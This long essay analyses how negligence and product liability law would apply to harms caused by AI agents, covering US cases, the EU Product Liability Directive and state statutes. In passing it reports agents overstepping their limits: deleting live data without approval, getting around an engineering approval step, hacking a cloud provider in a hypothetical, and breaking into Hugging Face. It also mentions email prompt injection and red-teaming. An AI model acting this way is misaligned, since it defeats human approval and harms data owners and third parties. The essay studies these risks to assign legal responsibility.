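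Abungu argues that the developer, rather than the victim, should bear the risk of an AI agent's unpredictable behaviour. Engineers choose which parts of a problem to specify. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. The developer of an AI agent specifies a goal and lets training find a way to reach it. Developers could use simpler models that people can understand, such as decision trees, but they prefer accuracy. They also choose to let the agent act without a person deciding each step. Because these choices make the agent unpredictable, and developers make them for their own benefit, Abungu concludes that developers should not be able to use that unpredictability as an excuse.

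Abungu argues that more thoughtful design could reduce AI's opacity, rejecting the objection that opacity is part of the technology and not a choice. Another objection is that AI companies spend heavily on making models easier to interpret, which Abungu regards as an attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first. Abungu also responds to the objection that the whole industry builds AI this way, noting that courts can find an industry's normal practice careless.

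The reply about opacity is the weakest, because nobody can build a useful coding agent from a decision tree. The developer could only choose between an opaque agent and no agent. The argument is much stronger for autonomy, because somebody decided that the agent could delete live data without asking and could easily have required it to ask first.

Abungu's proposal is fairly modest. Judges deciding whether there was a duty would treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer might get the case dismissed by arguing that nobody could have predicted that particular error. Under the proposal, the case would continue, but the developer could still persuade a jury that it had been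 careful. The proposal would make little difference in Oregon, and it would not help the car rental firms, since it excludes purely financial losses.

### Agents that clearly malfunction

A plaintiff who establishes foreseeability still has to prove breach, and that may require expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the best-qualified experts used to work for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a *malfunction doctrine*, under which a jury could find a developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness if its model behaved in a clearly flawed way.

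Courts already have a similar rule, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"). When a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, for example, jurors may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless. For AI, Ramakrishnan suggests treating behaviour as a malfunction if it would be a crime or an intentional wrong had a person done it, or if it violates a clear expectation of safety. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify only under the second test, because a person who deleted the volume by mistake would not have committed an intentional wrong.

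Whether the inference is fair depends on how often careful companies' agents malfunction too. Suppose an approval step prevents 80% of deletions, so a careless company has 20 a year and a careful one has four. If half of all companies are careful, careless companies cause five out of every six deletions, and inferring negligence from a deletion is reasonable. If nine in ten companies are careful, careless companies cause only about 36% of deletions, and the inference would usually be wrong. The doctrine therefore seems better suited to gross failures that careful companies almost never have. Ramakrishnan's main examples, such as a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide, are of this kind. Jurors could still reject the inference after seeing the developer's test results and how the developer responded to them.

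A "reasonable agent" standard would go further and judge the agent's own action, much as courts judge a person's. It is hard to say what courts should compare the agent with. A careful human engineer would have checked before deleting the volume, but people and agents make different mistakes. If courts compare the agent with other agents, the standard will be low whenever most agents are reckless. Courts would also have to extend to agents the rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs.

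English law does not extend that rule to AI, because an AI tool isn't a person, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement, as summarised by the law firm Slaughter and May. When a chatbot makes a false statement, the taskforce suggests that courts should focus on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment rather than on the false statement itself. On this approach, the company's safety documents are central to the case. They would matter much less under a reasonable agent standard, since a company would have to pay if its agent acted unreasonably, however good its documents were.

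### What testing does to a negligence claim

Red-teaming can help or hurt a defendant. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. In a response quoted by Ramakrishnan, OpenAI defended itself by saying that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

But the two deletions in the invented company's tests would prove that its managers knew of the risk, and the rest of its file would help jurors estimate P and L. If the managers had launched without the $300,000 approval step, they would find that decision very hard to defend. The jury might also award punitive damages for disregarding a known risk. If they had added the step and repeated the failed tasks, the two deletions would support the company's claim that it took care.

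What a defendant knew may even affect whether it owed a duty. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for financial losses caused by an employee's fraud, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit it. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a similar duty for developers whose agents commit fraud or other serious wrongs. Such a duty would also help victims who had lost only money. A red-team report showing that an agent deceives people would then be evidence of what the developer knew, much like a warning in an employee's personnel file.

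A company gains little legal protection by not looking for problems, because courts also consider what it should have known. Failing to test can itself be a breach if the test was cheap compared with the harm it would have prevented. The plaintiff must then prove that testing would have prevented the harm, which Weil thinks will often be hard because AI models are opaque.

When errors are frequent, the plaintiff can prove part of the case by calculating how likely testing was to reveal them. If the invented agent's true failure rate is 2 per 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has an 18% chance of revealing a deletion, while a test of 10,000 tasks has an 86% chance. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and the chance of revealing a deletion passes 50% at about 3,500 tasks. The plaintiff would therefore need to persuade the jury that a reasonable company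 would have run at least that many and acted on what it found.

Courts sometimes make it easier to prove that negligence caused the harm. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that if conduct was negligent because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury could find that the negligence had caused it. Ramakrishnan expects courts to give similar leeway to plaintiffs with strong evidence of an AI developer's carelessness.

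### What a deployer has to do

Most deployers can't retrain the model they use or see how it reaches its decisions, but they can choose a suitable agent, limit what it can do and monitor its work. For Herbosch, the main question is whether the deployer could reasonably rely on this agent for this task. Under the Carroll Towing formula, relying on it may be acceptable if further precautions would cost far more than the harm they would prevent.

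Choosing an agent that is clearly unsuitable for the job will usually be negligent. If the agent is suitable, the right amount of supervision depends partly on what the deployer can check. A doctor can compare an agent's reading of a scan with the scan itself, but someone without medical training can only check whether the agent's explanation makes sense. If nobody can check individual results, Herbosch would look at the decision to use the agent and to keep using it. A deployer whose agent has deleted data twice in its first month should no longer rely on the failure rate from before launch.

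Limiting access is often the cheapest precaution. Suppose an engineer could replace a full-access token with a narrower one for $500, and the possible loss is $1 million. The change is worthwhile if it removes more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of that loss. Few deployers could justify keeping the wider token. PocketOS might be able to justify it if Crane is right that Railway's tokens could not be restricted.

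Monitoring is more difficult because people lose concentration when they watch a machine do routine work. Herbosch suggests slightly relaxing the standard of care for deployers in this position. That seems fair for the tired employee but less justified for the company, which could have arranged the work to need fewer approvals.

An approval step must also be impossible for the agent to bypass. A member of IMDA's working group described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering's permission to deploy the fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the restriction. The invented company's approval step will prevent 80% of losses only if the database itself blocks every deletion that a person hasn't approved. Telling the agent to ask first would be cheaper but much less reliable.

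According to Slaughter and May, the UK taskforce thinks professionals could be negligent for using an unsuitable AI model or failing to check its output. They could also be negligent for not using AI when a competent professional would have, so avoiding agents may not always be the safe choice.

### Singapore's hypothetical case

The Singapore working group tested these ideas on a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y and always instructs it to ask before doing anything sensitive. She tells it to sign up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs personal details from a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so the agent hacks into Z's servers. The hack causes further downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers suffer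 identity theft.

IMDA lists what each party could reasonably have done. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosed where those safeguards were weak. Company Y could have tested whether the agent followed instructions or acted illegally, then added protections if the results were poor. Alice could have watched the agent constantly, but this would defeat the purpose of having one. The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", who would probably have done no more than she did.

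The victims would still face several problems. Company Y had no relationship with Z or its customers, so a Singapore court might find that it owed them no duty. The court might also find that hacking was too far removed from booking a class to be foreseeable. Some members of the group answered that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so unpredictable behaviour is foreseeable. Like the statement that "an agent may cause harm", this answer doesn't specify a type of harm, and the group recognised that foreseeability would remain a problem unless somebody did so.

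The group also accepted that the hack could have happened even if everyone involved had taken reasonable care. In that case, negligence law would leave the loss with Z and its customers. The UK taskforce takes much the same view. It thinks a developer or deployer could be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. If no one is at fault, it thinks the victim normally bears the loss unless a contract or a strict liability rule shifts it.

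Foreseeability would be less of an obstacle now than in May 2026, because the Hugging Face break-in happened that July. The parties would probably argue instead about Company Y's test report, particularly whether Y had tested what the agent did when it was blocked from something it needed and the user was unavailable. If Y had run that test many times and the agent had always waited, Z and its customers could well lose.

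## How product liability law judges the agent itself

A victim who can't prove that anyone was careless may still have a claim about the agent itself. Jurors in a product liability case judge the product the company sold, whereas negligence depends on the company's conduct. Liability for a defective product is strict, and the victim doesn't have to be the buyer. Florida's Supreme Court, for example, extended this protection to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

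In this example, the invented company sells its agent to businesses that run it on their own databases, and one of those customers suffers the $1 million loss. If the company ran the agent itself, it might be providing a service, which strict product liability does not usually cover. The customer would also face an obstacle because many courts reject product liability claims for purely financial loss, as they do in negligence.

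### Three kinds of defect

A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design. A copy of the agent would have one if an engineer accidentally shipped it without the confirmation step that every other copy had. Such cases should be rare, because copies of software are normally identical. The risk of unauthorised deletion is a fault in the design, because every copy of the agent has the same 2 in 10,000 chance of deleting data. A plaintiff might still argue that each unauthorised deletion departs from the intended design, since nobody wanted it.

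A *design defect* is a flaw in the design that makes every copy of a product unreasonably dangerous. Courts use two main tests to identify one. A *failure to warn* is the lack of a warning or instruction that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

A plaintiff doesn't always have to identify the exact defect, because product liability law already has the malfunction doctrine, which Ramakrishnan wants to extend to negligence law.

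### The risk-utility test

Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh a design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design. In 1998, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many state courts, made this comparison part of its definition of a design defect. Under that definition, the plaintiff must identify a *reasonable alternative design* that would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost.

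In the running example, the alternative design is an agent that cannot delete anything without a person's approval. The arithmetic is the same as under the Carroll Towing formula. Approval costs $300,000 a year and prevents $800,000 of expected losses, so the design without it is defective. The company's customers would bear most of that cost in staff time, but jurors can count it regardless of who pays.

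How carefully the company made its decision matters less than it would in a negligence case. Suppose its managers studied the approval step for six months, consulted outside experts and honestly concluded that customers would approve every request without reading it. Jurors in a negligence case might find this reasonable. In a product case, the study helps the company only if the managers were right about the design.

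Whether an agent is defective for lacking a safeguard depends largely on the safeguards it already has. Suppose the agent held deleted data for 48 hours, as Railway's dashboard did, and this prevented 70% of the expected loss. Requiring approval would then prevent 80% of the remaining $300,000, or $240,000, which is less than the approval step costs. An agent that deleted without asking would no longer be defective, because customers could usually undo its mistakes.

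A developer could also offer approval as an optional setting. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court considered a school bus sold without an optional reversing alarm. It held that a seller may escape liability if the buyer knows the product well, the product is reasonably safe without the device in some normal uses, and the buyer is better placed to judge the need for it. A customer with its own database engineers might meet these conditions, but a small car rental firm probably wouldn't.

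States differ on what each side must prove. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff who shows that the design caused the injury can shift to the manufacturer the burden of proving that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court refused to require plaintiffs to prove an alternative design.

### The consumer expectations test

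Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The plaintiff does not have to present an alternative design or cost figures. Few people who buy an agent to maintain a database expect it to delete the database, so the invented company would probably lose. Its advertising could make matters worse if it promised "Destructive Guardrails", as Cursor did, because customers would then expect the guardrails to work.

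The test is harder to apply to failure rates. Most people don't know whether one unauthorised deletion in 5,000 tasks is unusually bad for an agent. California allows the test only when jurors can form an expectation of the product from everyday experience, and a judge there might decide that AI agents are still too unfamiliar.

Publicised deletions help plaintiffs in negligence cases, but they can also lower consumers' expectations, so a bad record across the industry could protect the companies responsible for it. Courts can avoid this by considering what consumers are entitled to expect, even if they have learned to put up with less.

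### What the safety file can prove

A company cannot defeat a pure defect claim by showing that it took care. If its agent deleted someone's data, months of testing and a signed launch form do not make the agent any safer for that person, and a judge may exclude this evidence as irrelevant. The same records can still matter in other ways.

A company's risk documents are most damaging when a plaintiff uses them to prove that it rejected a safer design. Suppose an engineer wrote in a memo that an approval step would cost $300,000, estimated that it would stop four in five deletions, and ended with "cut for launch". The plaintiff would then hardly need an expert to show that the alternative was feasible and affordable. But in California, the defendant might want to show jurors a good risk assessment, because the defendant has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

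Documents can also support a *state-of-the-art defence*, the argument that nobody could have made the product safer with the knowledge available when the company sold it. This is a complete defence in some states and one piece of evidence in others. A Florida statute requires jurors in design cases to consider what was known when the product was made, not when the injury occurred. The defence wouldn't help the invented company, because confirmation prompts for deletions have existed for decades.

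A developer whose agent obeyed malicious instructions hidden in an email might argue that nobody knew how to prevent such attacks completely. The Gray Swan competition offers some support for this, because participants broke all 13 models. However, the success rate was 17 times higher against the weakest model than against the strongest, so a plaintiff injured by the weakest could use the same results to argue that a much safer design already existed.

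In a failure-to-warn claim, the two deletions in testing show that the company knew of a risk that its customers might not have known. A useful warning would give the failure rate and tell customers to keep separate backups. But a warning reaches only the people who read it, and the third party who loses $1 million may never have heard of the agent. Courts generally don't let a company rely on a warning when it could reasonably have removed the danger by changing the design.

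### Is AI software a product?

All of this assumes that the agent is legally a product. American product liability law grew up around physical goods, and courts have generally refused to treat words, images and ideas as products. Software falls somewhere between these two categories.

The leading AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service rather than a product. On 21 May 2025, the judge allowed the product claims to proceed to the extent that they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

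The distinction depends on the plaintiff's complaint. Garcia objected to what the chatbots had said about sex and suicide, but also to the app's design, which did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were only possible because of these alleged defects. Earlier decisions differed. A California state court had compared Facebook to a service, while a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product after one of its drivers hit someone.

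This reasoning should apply more easily to agents than to chatbots. If an agent deleted a database, the complaint would concern its permissions and missing confirmation steps, not an idea or an expression. It is less clear how a court would treat an agent that customers rent by the month and that runs entirely on the developer's servers.

The ruling only decided that the case could continue. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed at that stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats it as confirmation that courts are extending to AI the analysis they developed for social media. But Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*,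 warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. Families have since brought similar suits against Character.AI and OpenAI, but these also concern chatbots. A pending Senate bill would settle the question by creating a federal product claim for AI systems.

### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* is closer to an agent case because the product was driving. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla failed to warn drivers adequately. The jury agreed but assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver, George McGee. Tesla's 33% share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Naibel Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Dillon Angulo, according to Claims Journal. The jury therefore valued the whole loss at about $129 million.

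Tesla's appeal is still pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies filed a brief on 9 July urging the court not to impose a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). If the court accepts that argument broadly, AI developers will cite the ruling to defend agents that lack an approval step, as long as their competitors' agents lack one too. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut the $200 million punitive award to about $128 million.

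The verdict shows that jurors will hold the maker of an automated system liable even when they mostly blame the user. It is weaker evidence of how they would divide fault over an agent that works unsupervised overnight. Jurors would then have to assign the user's 67% share of the fault to someone else, perhaps the deployer that chose the agent's permissions.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

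European Union legislators have settled that software is a product, listing it as one in the final text of Directive 2024/2853, published by the Council of the European Union. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, reads the directive as covering AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component, such as the underlying model, can be liable alongside it.

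The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but a correction moved the start a day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless somebody substantially modifies them. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger. A company's risk assessment can therefore affect which law applies to its agent.

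A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. This standard resembles the American consumer expectations test, although the word "entitled" lets courts ignore low expectations.

However, only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It would not cover the invented victim's business database or the car rental firms' bookings. Nor does it cover money that an agent wastes or sends to the wrong place, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out in an article about JPMorgan leaving its customers to bear losses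 caused by its AI agent.

Suppose a family buys an agent to organise its computer and the agent deletes 15 years of photographs. The family would have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove.

If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. The company may also have to compile its test data into a form a layperson can follow. This is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where parties already have to hand over documents. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes further than existing Belgian law.

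The court must presume that the agent was defective if the company withholds this evidence, if the agent breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Deleting photographs when asked to sort them looks like an obvious malfunction. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The company can rebut all of these presumptions, and would naturally start with its test records.

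Manufacturers also remain responsible for what they control after the sale, including updates and failures to provide security fixes. The ability to supply updates counts as control, so most developers of commercial agents will keep this responsibility for years. If a developer later replaces the agent's model and doubles the agent's failure rate, it can't defend itself by showing that the version it originally sold was safe. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market.

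The directive includes a version of the state-of-the-art defence, usually called the *development-risk defence*. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was on the market and under the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. If the invented company had run only 100 tests, it would have had a 98% chance of seeing no deletions and might honestly have believed the agent was safe. It would still have no defence, because 10,000 tests would probably have revealed the problem. Countries may drop the defence in some circumstances, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

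*Benavides* would probably have ended differently under these rules, because a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party is also at fault. Tesla would have owed Benavides Leon's family and Angulo the whole loss, which the Florida jury valued at $129 million, and would then have had to seek a contribution from McGee. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, so the total could well have been lower.

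Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were going to be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. The delay matters to victims because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria acts, an Austrian family would have to rely on the old law, which courts would interpret as far as possible to match the directive.

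Victims whom the directive doesn't cover must use national negligence or contract law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, then withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split in the European Parliament over whether to bring such rules back.

### Should agents count as products?

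A Green member of the European Parliament, quoted by Stanciuc, argued for strict rules by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The developer chooses the agent's defaults, can update every copy and can spread the cost of accidents across its customers. A stranger whose data the agent deletes can do none of this, and shouldn't have to reconstruct a company's internal decisions to be compensated.

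Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should remain the main regime for general-purpose AI. Product liability may not cover models that a developer gives away or uses only internally, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still under test. Product liability also separates products from procedures, although much of an agent's safety comes from the company's procedures, such as monitoring and staged release. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence better accounts for benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. A developer that had to pay for every harm, but earned only part of the value its model created, might hold back useful systems.

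These are good reasons to keep negligence, but they do little to justify excluding product claims, since plaintiffs can bring both, as Garcia did. Letting an agent delete live data without approval is a design choice, just as leaving the guard off a saw is. The practical difference between the two claims may also be smaller than the phrase "strict liability" suggests. Under the risk-utility test, the invented company would owe nothing for the $200,000 a year in expected losses that remain after it adds the approval step, unless the plaintiff could identify another safeguard worth its cost.

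## How much protection standards and statutes give to companies that test and document

The invented company could defend its launch by showing that its competitors' agents also delete data without asking, that it followed a published standard, or that it obeyed every relevant statute. American courts give these arguments some weight but rarely treat any of them as a complete defense. The best-known case on the subject also involves boats.

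### Industry custom

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had predicted the storm, and other tugs on the route had taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand noted that only one tug line supplied its crews with receivers, so the owner had largely followed industry practice. Hand held the owner liable anyway, because receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

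Industry custom still counts as evidence, and falling below it hurts a company more than meeting it helps. If most competing agents ask for approval before deleting data, the invented company can hardly argue that approval is impractical. If none ask, that is some sign that customers find approval a nuisance, but the plaintiff's lawyer can still point out that a $300,000 precaution would have prevented $800,000 in losses.

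Following custom protects doctors much more. In most malpractice cases, a doctor who did what competent colleagues would have done has met the standard of care. Exceptions are rare. A famous one is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

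AI companies look more like the tug owners than like doctors. Courts defer to doctors partly because doctors have long training, a licence and a relationship with the patient. Nobody licenses the people who deploy agents, the industry's customs are only a few years old, and many victims are strangers to the company. Custom may also be hard to prove, since few companies publish safety results for their agents.

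### Voluntary standards

A published standard is easier to prove than a custom. The most cited one in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released in January 2023. It groups a company's work under four headings: assigning responsibility (govern), working out what could go wrong (map), testing for it (measure) and deciding what to do about the results (manage).

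NIST does not tell companies how much risk to accept. The invented company could follow the whole framework, record 2 deletions in 10,000 tasks, decide that this was tolerable and launch without an approval step. Its records of a sensible process would help against an accusation of recklessness, but they would not rebut the plaintiff's main point that an easy precaution was missing.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, has a similar limit. An outside auditor can certify that a company has a working system for managing AI, with policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and regular reviews. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, not how its agents perform, so two certified companies can sell agents with very different failure rates. It is still better evidence than the company's own assurance because an independent auditor has checked the system.

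Guidance written for agents is more specific, so it is more useful to whichever side the facts favour. In December 2025 OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, listed misuse of tools and abuse of access privileges among the ten main risks of agents. In January 2026 Singapore's IMDA published a governance framework for agents that recommends limiting their access and requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Both documents were public before the PocketOS deletion in April. A lawyer for the car rental firms could use them to show that the risk was known and the precautions were ordinary. A deployer that had followed them would have more persuasive evidence than a certificate, because it could show the jury the exact setting that blocked unapproved deletions.

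Courts usually let expert witnesses rely on standards like these, but neither following nor ignoring one settles the question of breach.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved.

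Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors and isn't legally binding. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* adds that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A company that signed it and then skipped the audit would not have broken a statute.

The signatories' promises may still matter in a negligence case. They promised controls to stop their models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. If another model breaks into a company's servers, the victim's lawyer will read that promise to the jury as the developer's own account of what responsible companies do. The defendant can answer that the promise is an aspiration and that reasonable care never requires perfection. This defense is weaker for the promised audit and board committee,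 because any company can arrange those.

Breaking a public promise can also lead to claims outside negligence. At a Senate hearing the day after the signing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested using the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices against AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that consumer protection liability extends to what a company's agents do.

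The accord offers a deployer almost no protection. Neither PocketOS nor Cursor's maker signed it, and its four layers have little to do with tokens left in files.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release. A pass from such a body would be good evidence of care, particularly if the body sometimes failed its own members' models. But Hand wrote in *The T.J. Hooper* that an industry "never may set its own tests", so a jury could still find the tests too easy.

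### Breaking a statute and obeying one

Statutes carry more weight than standards, mostly when a defendant breaks them. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died in a collision while driving a buggy at night without the lights that a New York statute required. Judge Cardozo treated the missing lights as negligence in itself, or *negligence per se*. This doctrine applies if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred and to protect the kind of person who was harmed. The plaintiff must still prove that the violation caused the harm. California presumes negligence but lets the defendant rebut the presumption, while some states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence.

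Obeying a statute protects a company much less, because courts usually treat safety rules as minimum requirements. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent.

Some states give more credit for compliance in product liability cases. Under a Texas statute, a court presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk in question. The plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. The NIST framework is voluntary, so following it would not trigger the presumption.

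Few statutes set AI safety requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The state's attorney general can enforce the plan, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deleting a customer's database is not the kind of harm the act was written to prevent, so the customer could not use a violation to prove negligence.

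That could change if Congress required testing. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A court might then treat a developer's failure to run a required test as a breach of its duty of care, without the jury weighing costs and benefits.

### What states have enacted

Texas has enacted the clearest reward for red-teaming, but its scope is narrow. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group.

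A defendant is not liable under the act if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming, through feedback from others, or by following state agencies' guidelines. Internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile (a 2024 supplement to the main framework) or another recognised framework. A company that follows NIST must therefore still have found the violation to use this defence. The defence does not expressly require the company to fix the violation, although a separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure violations after the attorney general notifies them.

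Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so private plaintiffs cannot sue under it. If the invented company's customer sues over a lost database, the Texas defence would not apply. The company could cite the act as a sign that legislators value red-teaming, but a jury could still find that the company tested well and then ignored the results.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment by automated systems. A company that followed the act's rules on documentation, risk management and disclosure would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, but only in cases brought by the attorney general. The act also had a separate defence for companies that found and cured a violation and followed NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or an equivalent.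 Legislators postponed the act, then replaced it in May 2026, before its duties had applied, with a narrower law on automated decisions. The new law dropped both the duty of care and the presumption.

California's Assembly Bill 316 gives companies no credit for testing, but it makes their test records more important. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from blaming the AI's autonomy. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer therefore has to explain what it knew and did, and will rely largely on its safety file to do so. According to Duball, a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in already argues that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

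Ohio has a real safe harbour in tort. Since 2018, a business there has had a defence that can completely defeat private plaintiffs' tort claims that poor security led to a data breach, if it maintained and followed a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The defence might protect a deployer whose agent leaked customers' records, but probably not one whose agent deleted them.

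### Proposals in Congress and the states

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better. Eastland also notes that few precedents establish how careful developers have to be. Legislators have proposed very different ways to fill that gap.

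The most generous proposals would protect developers who publish information about their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield a developer from civil liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, makes an error while using its AI with a client. The developer would have to publish documents describing the model and its design, and keep them current. The shield would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would go further for the most advanced models, protecting developers even from claims over at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. This protection would apply only if the developer had published its safety plan and reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

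Under both bills, a developer that had published the right documents would not be liable for ordinary carelessness. That is especially hard to justify in the Illinois bill, because the victims of a disaster on the scale it covers would mostly be people who had never used the product or read the developer's plan.

California's Senate Bill 813 proposed a better basis for legal protection. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI systems, and developers of certified systems would have had protection in suits over personal injury or property damage. Supporters of this approach generally favour a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which lets the plaintiff show that the certifier missed something or that the developer misled it. If developers choose and pay their certifiers, the one with the easiest tests may get the most business, so the state would have to check how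 often certified systems failed in use.

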